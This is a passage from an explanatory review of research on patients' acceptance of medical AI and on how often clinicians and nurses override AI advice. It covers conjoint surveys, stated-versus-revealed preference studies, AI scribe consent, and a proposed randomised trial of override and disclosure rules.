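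Researchers can also influence a feature's importance less visibly, through the levels they give it. Zhang and colleagues describe a Chinese experiment in which diagnosis took 0, 15 or 30 minutes while accuracy ranged from 60 to 100 per cent. Waiting half an hour is a minor nuisance, but a program that is wrong in 40 per cent of cases is alarming, so accuracy was bound to look more important than speed. According to the tutorial *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, a feature may also seem more important just because it has more levels.

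Importance scores from different studies are hard to compare even when the features match. Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, adapted the Danish survey for 596 people in Singapore. Responsibility again came first, with 31.5 per cent of the total compared with 46.8 per cent in Denmark. The scores have to add up to 100, so a larger share for one feature leaves less for the others. The severity of the illness accounted for about 11 per cent in Singapore and 1.5 per cent in Denmark, so the lower score for responsibility does not necessarily mean that Singaporeans care less about having a responsible doctor.

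The two surveys are still useful evidence about accountability, which patients in the Belgian interviews also valued, but they do not separate it from making the decision. A physician who is "responsible for the decision" could make it, answer for it, or both.

### How much accuracy would replace a radiologist?

*Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to calculate how much accuracy people would trade for a change in the AI's role. In Australia, two radiologists normally read each mammogram independently, and a third settles disagreements. The researchers asked 802 people eligible for screening to choose between programmes in which AI played different roles. They described the AI's accuracy by the share of radiologists it outperformed, from 75 to 100 per cent.

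Each extra percentage point on this scale added 0.022 to a programme's score. The baseline was a programme in which two specialists could both see the AI's results. Replacing one specialist with AI lowered the score by 0.300, using AI to decide which mammograms specialists would examine lowered it by 0.628, and using AI alone lowered it by 1.153. Dividing each reduction by 0.022 gives the percentage-point improvement needed to offset it.

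| Role of the AI | Improvement needed to compensate |
|---|---|
| Replaces one of two specialists | 14 points |
| Selects the mammograms that specialists examine | 29 points |
| Reads all mammograms alone | 52 points |

An AI that outperformed 94 per cent of radiologists, instead of 80 per cent, would make up for losing one of the two specialists. But the survey's scale covered only 25 points, so even moving from the bottom to the top would not compensate for either of the larger changes. The figure of 52 points is therefore evidence only that people strongly disliked the idea of AI working alone. Faster results could not realistically compensate them either. The researchers calculated that AI alone would have to deliver results 39 days sooner, but the usual wait is 14 days.

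Ownership mattered as well as accuracy and human involvement. Ownership by an international company that profits from the AI lowered a programme's score by 0.840 compared with ownership by the Australian health department. People minded company ownership more than losing one of the two specialists.

The average of 52 points also describes almost none of the participants. Pearce and colleagues found three groups with different preferences. Accuracy mattered most to 40 per cent of participants, and using AI alone made no significant difference to them. Another 42 per cent were so averse to AI alone that offsetting their aversion would take a gain of about 156 points in accuracy, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. The remaining 18 per cent disliked every reduction in the human role and strongly opposed foreign ownership. The estimates for this group are erratic, however, and even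 imply that it preferred less accurate AI.

Participants would accept AI much more readily if one specialist remained. The 42 per cent who were most averse to AI alone would need an improvement of about 22 points to accept AI in place of one of the two specialists. That is a large improvement, but it is at least within the range of the survey. The description "one specialist and one AI" does not specify who prevails if they disagree, so these participants may have wanted a human to look at the image, to make the decision, or both.

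## From scenarios to clinical care

Participants in the conjoint experiments answered questions about hypothetical care, and none had a rash photographed or a mammogram read as a result. Real patients are ill and have to act, often over many visits. They may never notice the AI, and the clinicians who treat them have less time than someone filling in a survey. Researchers have tested some of these differences much better than others.

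### Do people act on the preferences they state?

Swiss citizenship referendums provide an unusually good test. Until 2003, some municipalities voted on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and then voted in secret. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared these votes with survey answers.

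In 2014 the researchers sampled 1,979 citizens at random from the same municipalities and showed them invented applicants, who varied in seven features such as age, education and country of origin. Each participant saw the applicants in one of five formats. Some read a paragraph about one applicant at a time, as in many vignette experiments. Others saw two applicants side by side in a table, as in a conjoint experiment. One version of the table made them choose between the two, and the other let them accept or reject both. The researchers then measured the error in each feature's effect, meaning the gap between its effect in the survey and its effect in the real votes.

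| Format | Average error (percentage points) | Largest error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 | 9 |
| Two applicants in paragraphs | 3 | 15 |
| Two applicants in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 |

The real voters were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia than similar applicants from the Netherlands. Participants who saw the two-applicant table applied almost exactly the same penalty. The penalty was too small to detect among those who read one paragraph at a time, although that format looked most like the official leaflet. In that group, 72 per cent accepted every applicant, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw the two-applicant table, so many were probably not reading closely.

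Even the best format underestimated how many real applicants would be rejected, implying about 21 per cent when the true figure was 37 per cent. If experiments on medical AI have the same weakness, the finding that a clinician's presence adds 18.4 points to a visit's appeal is more trustworthy than any estimate of how many patients would accept the visit. But *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the source of that finding, forced people to choose one visit from each pair, and in Switzerland a forced choice exaggerated the effect of long residence by 21 points.

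The Swiss case was also easier to imitate than a medical visit. Voters knew little about most applicants beyond the leaflet, so a survey could give participants almost the same information. A patient can also draw on the physician's manner, her own symptoms, and perhaps years of experience with the clinic.

Health researchers have checked whether conjoint experiments predict who will accept a treatment or service. *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences* (Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues, 2015) compared parents' answers with their real decisions about vaccinating a newborn against hepatitis B. *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) found 14 studies of this kind, on subjects such as flu vaccination, bowel cancer screening and devices for sleep apnoea, and combined the results of 10. The experiments correctly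 classified 89 per cent of the people who actually accepted a service, but only 52 per cent of those who declined it.

These two figures determine how far a typical experiment would misjudge uptake:

predicted uptake = 0.89 × real uptake + 0.48 × (1 − real uptake)

If 50 of 100 patients would actually accept a service, a conjoint experiment would predict about 69. If only 20 would accept it, the prediction would be 56. Conjoint experiments may therefore be least reliable for the services that patients like least. The 14 studies varied widely, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Experiments in clinical settings were better at identifying people who would decline.

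None of the 14 studies tested whether people make the same trade-offs in real life as in the experiment. This review therefore does not support the estimate that 14 points of accuracy would make up for losing one of two radiologists, even though the method predicts simple acceptance fairly well. Vaccination also differs from AI advice in that parents can refuse a vaccine, whereas patients often have no chance to refuse when a program analyzes their scans.

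### Healthy participants and ill patients

In the experiments by Hainmueller and colleagues, surveying the wrong people reduced accuracy more than using the wrong format. When they repeated the forced-choice version with students and staff at a university in Zurich, 14 of the 21 estimated effects differed significantly from the real votes, compared with 6 in the sample of voters. The largest error rose to 28 points, and the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants no longer appeared.

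The participants in Schaffernak and colleagues' German eye-clinic experiments were much younger than most patients with glaucoma or diabetic eye disease. Clinician oversight mattered more to older people in the smartwatch experiment, so a young sample may understate how much patients value a human check. Illness itself could also affect preferences, since someone who is losing her sight may care mainly about accuracy, or may want a doctor she knows.

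There is little evidence from seriously ill people. Some of it concerns AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Scribes are not decision support, because they need not advise on diagnosis or treatment, but they are among the few AI tools that doctors regularly ask patients to accept. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a 2025 pilot in palliative care, two trainee doctors asked 21 patients for consent and all agreed. With so few patients, this result is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 13 per cent.

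### How many patients refuse?

Larger surveys also suggest that few patients refuse a scribe. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, 141 of whom used a scribe. Of these, 89 routinely asked for consent, and 79 of the 89 reported that no more than 10 per cent of patients declined. These are the doctors' own estimates, and early adopters may remember objections less well than people who dislike the software.

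Patients may agree partly because they know little about what they are agreeing to. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, surveyed 103 patients of a New York health system who had experience with scribes. After a brief description, 81.6 per cent consented, compared with 55.3 per cent when the description also covered the AI's features, the storage of data and the companies involved. The participants had signed up for a paid feedback survey of about an hour, so they probably gave the details more thought than a patient would at the start of an appointment.

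More patients might refuse AI that contributes to a diagnosis. In the same survey, 63.1 per cent of respondents were comfortable with AI for routine notes, 42.7 per cent with AI that supports reasoning about treatment, and 30.1 per cent with AI that supports diagnosis. Data on how many patients refuse AI that reads scans are much harder to find, probably because few clinics let patients refuse it.

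Doctors can also lower the refusal rate by choosing whom to ask. Some clinicians told Lawrence and colleagues that they went by a "gut feeling" about which patients would dislike the scribe. Suppose 15 of a doctor's 100 patients would refuse. If she correctly guesses 10 of them and leaves the scribe off for them, five of the 90 she asks will refuse, and her refusal rate will be under 6 per cent instead of 15.

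Patients who agree to a scribe at the start of a visit may also ask the doctor to switch it off partway through or hesitate before disclosing something sensitive, according to *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, an observation and interview study. In the New York survey, 35 per cent of patients said they would censor themselves about mental health, and 51.5 per cent about illegal activity. A patient who consents and then leaves out a symptom is counted as accepting the scribe, although her care may suffer more than if she had refused.

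*Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* found that some respondents opposed AI in consultations under any circumstances. Low refusal rates in practice may mean that such people are rare, or that they find it hard to say no to a doctor in person.

### When patients do not notice the AI

In vignette studies, researchers tell participants about the AI and often exclude anyone who misremembers what they were told. Clinics inform patients less thoroughly. Of 141 British doctors who used an AI scribe, 52 did not routinely ask for consent. One doctor thought the scribe was no different from a dictaphone, which she had never asked patients for consent to use. Another relied on notices on doors and desks.

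Patients who overlook such a notice cannot react to it. If AI has no other effect on their trust, then

average effect in the clinic = share of patients who notice × effect on those who notice

In the first eye-clinic experiment, a program that suggested a diagnosis lowered trust by 0.28 points. If a quarter of real patients noticed the program and reacted the same way, average trust would fall by 0.07 points. Few studies could detect such a small change. Many Americans do not know whether AI has played a part in their care, so a clinic might see no reaction from its patients and wrongly conclude that they had accepted the software.

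### How often clinicians override AI advice

Some figures on how often clinicians override AI come from deployed systems. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a 2025 review of programs that look for bleeding in brain scans, lists override rates between 14.7 and 22.7 per cent for seven products.

An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. The review gives an override rate of 17.3 per cent for one of the products, made by Aidoc. The program missed 11.2 per cent of bleeds and raised a false alarm on 5.8 per cent of scans without one. If a hospital ran it on 1,000 scans, 100 of them with a bleed, it would miss about 11 bleeds and raise about 52 false alarms. It would flag about 141 scans and be wrong on about 63 of the 1,000.

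If users overrode 17.3 per cent of all results, they made 173 overrides, at least 110 of which rejected a correct result. If they overrode 17.3 per cent of the flagged scans, they made only about 24 overrides and accepted at least 28 false alarms. The same percentage could therefore come from users who override far too often or not often enough.

Researchers also need to know the correct diagnosis to judge an override. Hospitals seldom know it when the decision is made, so the clearest figures come from stored images. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, described earlier, reports what clinicians with different levels of experience did when their first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The figures for junior trainees can be calculated from the totals.

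| Clinicians | Disagreements | Rejected the AI's diagnosis | Final diagnosis right after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 34% | 42% (11 of 26) |
| Senior trainees | 187 | 16% | 47% (14 of 30) |
| Junior trainees | 236 | 20% | 17% (8 of 48) |

Senior and junior trainees rejected the AI's diagnosis about equally often, but the seniors were nearly three times as likely to be right when they did. A hospital that recorded only override rates would have missed the difference.

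Acceptance of treatment advice is harder to count, because a clinician can follow only part of the advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to choose treatment for real sepsis cases with the help of an AI model. The model recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Some clinicians ignored it throughout, some always accepted at least part of its advice, and some accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. Others negotiated, the researchers' term for following one part of a recommendation and changing or postponing another. Recording those decisions only as "accepted" or "overridden" would misdescribe them.

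Some clinicians never need to override a program because they do not consult it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi whose first AI assistant gave feedback only when a clinician asked. A clinician who distrusted the assistant could choose not to ask, and would then have an override rate of zero.

### What a low override rate can mean

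Clinicians may override only 5 per cent of a program's recommendations because it is right 95 per cent of the time, because they trust it too much to check, or because they have doubts but no time to act on them. If overriding means typing a reason and accepting takes one click, a tired doctor has an incentive to accept. Others may accept without reading the recommendation.

Independent experts can help tell these cases apart by reviewing a random sample of recommendations, including ones that clinicians accepted. If clinicians override half of the wrong recommendations and 2 per cent of the right ones, they are evidently checking. If they override both kinds equally often, their overrides are no better than chance. How long a recommendation stays open on the screen may help distinguish haste from confidence, though an expert clinician can also read quickly.

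A review of this kind also indicates roughly how many overrides to expect. In *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, an evaluation in four Kenyan facilities, experts judged 75 per cent of an AI system's recommendations correct and another 15 per cent partly correct. About one in ten was wrong, so staff who overrode only 5 per cent of the recommendations would have accepted at least half of the wrong ones.

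Even a clinician who agrees with a wrong recommendation may not have been influenced by it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong suggestion made the same mistake in 56.9 per cent of consultations. When the program ran in the background, where physicians could not see its suggestion, they made the same mistake in 40.4 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, and hard cases evidently mislead both people and software. Hospitals could make the same comparison by running a new program in the background for a few weeks before showing its output to staff.

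### Alarms, workload and repeated use

Participants in a scenario study usually see the AI in one sitting. In a hospital, clinicians may get dozens of alerts from the same program every week and draw good or bad lessons from them. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse in California interviewed for Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, estimated that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy required staff to check each one, which took nurses away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. The hospital's owner, Kaiser Permanente, replied that it tests its systems rigorously and that care teams make the decisions.

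If a nurse gets 12 alerts in a shift, spends five minutes on each and finds that half are false, she loses half an hour. She may then start reacting to alerts more slowly. Nogueira and Gleason, in *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, describe a home-care nurse who began responding later after three false alarms in a month. She had never formally overridden anything, but a late response to a real emergency could do the same harm as a wrong override.

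Hospitals can also withdraw a program. UC Davis Health in California tried a chest sensor called BioButton in its bone marrow transplant unit and dropped it after about a year because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitors. A nurse there told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and that nurses noticed the sickest patients sooner without the device. These individual accounts cannot show how often alarms wear nurses down, but a vignette that describes a single accurate alert leaves this problem out.

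Lack of time also affects the safeguard that worked best in the eye-clinic experiments, which was to have the physician form her own opinion before seeing the program's. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, about two-thirds of the doctors with scribes saw at least 26 patients a day. For these doctors, one extra minute per patient would add at least 26 minutes to the day. Participants who imagined the consultation could ask for the physician's independent assessment without having to wait for it.

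### Nurses who cannot change the result

Much of the research on override assumes a physician with the authority to overrule the AI. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, told Scientific American about an elderly woman whom the hospital's AI had flagged for possible sepsis. The protocol called for rapid intravenous fluids. Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter and feared that the fluid would collect in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to proceed because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The hospital declined to comment on the case but described AI as a support for its staff's judgement.

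Hart could only refuse an instruction, while the physician could change the treatment. Other hospitals may make this difference in authority explicit. Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that nurses at UC Davis Medical Center could not question a sepsis program's result without a doctor's approval.

The most quoted figures on such restrictions come from National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses. More than 2,300 of its members answered a survey between 18 January and 4 March 2024. In workplaces that use a score to predict a patient's outcome, risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40 per cent of nurses said they could not modify the score. Where devices assess pain or wounds from images and sounds, 29 per cent said they could not change the assessment.

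The union published these results while campaigning for a pause on AI in health care, and did not explain in its press release how it recruited respondents or how many members it invited. Nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The survey is good evidence that some nurses work under such restrictions, but weak evidence of how many do.

Other writers have made the results sound more general than they are. Healthcare Brew reported the 40 per cent as a share of all respondents, although it covers only those whose workplaces use such scores. Nogueira and Gleason wrote that most of the nurses "can't override the algorithm", but both published figures are below half.

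A nurse who cannot edit a score may still be free to act against it, for instance by calling a doctor to a patient rated low-risk. She has less freedom when the score determines staffing, because no decision she makes at the bedside can correct a shortage of nurses. Half of the union's respondents said that their employer used algorithms to estimate how ill patients were and how many hours of nursing they would need. Of these, 69 per cent said the results did not match their own assessments. Cathy Kennedy, a vice-president of the union, said that the software often underestimates how ill patients are and leaves units short of nurses.

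Patients told that "a human has the final say" may not realise that this human is not the person looking after them. None of the patient-trust experiments described earlier varied whether a nurse could object to the AI's advice.

### What a vignette study should report

Hillen and colleagues wrote the GROVE guideline to help readers judge how far a vignette experiment applies to real care. A steering group of seven researchers consulted 15 other experts and reduced an initial list of 15 criteria to six.

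| Criterion | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Why they used vignettes instead of studying real care |
| Vignette content | The medical setting, what they varied and kept constant, how they presented the vignettes, which experts helped, and how they piloted them |
| Outcomes | What they measured, why, and how they tried to bring it close to reality |
| Validity and realism | Whether participants noticed the varied detail and found the scenario believable |
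| Participants | Who could take part, and how well they match the people in the scenario and the people the results are meant for |
| Accessibility | Whether other researchers can obtain and reuse the materials |

The eye-clinic experiments followed this guideline. Schaffernak and colleagues first tested their scenarios on 380 people, whose comments led them to add clinical detail and pictures. In the first main experiment, participants gave the four scenarios average realism ratings of 5.50 to 5.62 out of 7. They could evidently picture the consultation, but people might react differently to a real diagnosis.

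GROVE sets standards for reporting, so a study can meet all six of its criteria and still use healthy young adults in place of elderly patients. Readers could at least see this and discount the results. For studies of AI, the most useful addition would be an estimate of how many real patients would ever learn the detail that the vignette varies.

### A trial to separate override from disclosure

A trial in eye clinics could measure how the two safeguards affect real care. Every clinic would use the same program, which suggests a diagnosis from photographs of the retina. The trial would combine two override rules with two disclosure rules.

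| | Patient receives a letter about the AI | Patient receives no letter |
|---|---|---|
| The physician can overrule the program alone | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| The physician needs a second physician's agreement | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Kempt and Nagel proposed the stricter rule for disagreements between physicians and AI. Forbidding all overrides would be a cleaner test, but it would require physicians to give treatment they believed was wrong. In an emergency, any physician in the trial, acting alone, could overrule the program.

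The letter would state that a program had examined the photographs and identify who could overrule it. Comparing group 1 with group 2, and group 3 with group 4, would show the effect of the letter. Patients without a letter would not know the override rule, so it could affect them only through the care they received. If the rule made a bigger difference to patients with a letter (groups 1 and 3) than to patients without one (groups 2 and 4), the extra difference would come from knowing the rule.

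Researchers would randomise whole clinics to an override rule, because physicians could not easily switch rules from one patient to the next. Within each clinic, they would randomise patients to receive the letter or not. For disclosure, the main outcome would be whether patients attended the follow-up or treatment that the physician recommended. For override, it would be whether the physician's final diagnosis matched that of independent specialists who had not seen the program's output. The researchers would also record patients' trust, refusals, the time each case took, and how many overrides were correct. The trial should last at least a year to give staff time to form habits.

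Randomising clinics requires more patients, because people at the same clinic tend to have similar results. The number needed grows by a factor of

1 + (patients per clinic − 1) × correlation between patients at the same clinic

Researchers would need about 1,100 patients in each group to detect a fall in attendance from 80 to 75 per cent with the usual 80 per cent power, if they randomised patients individually. If they randomised clinics instead, with 50 patients per clinic and a correlation of 0.02 between patients in the same clinic, they would need about twice as many patients, or roughly 4,300 in total across 86 clinics. Measuring the effect on diagnosis might require even more patients, since the override rule matters only when the physician and the program disagree.

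The main ethical difficulty concerns the groups that receive no letter. If researchers asked those patients for informed consent to the trial, they would have to mention the AI, and the comparison would no longer be possible. An ethics committee might let the clinics consent on their patients' behalf if the program was already part of normal care, a general notice mentioned the research, and everyone received a full explanation afterwards. The trial could not run in Texas or Italy, where the law requires physicians to tell patients about the AI. Elsewhere, it would still mean withholding information that most people say they want.

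If the committee refused, researchers could give every patient the letter and randomise its timing. Half would read it before the consultation and half straight afterwards, so every patient would know about the AI before making any decision about treatment. Researchers could then measure the effect of disclosure by comparing the two groups' trust at the end of the consultation. However, they could no longer use attendance at follow-up to learn what happens when patients are never told.
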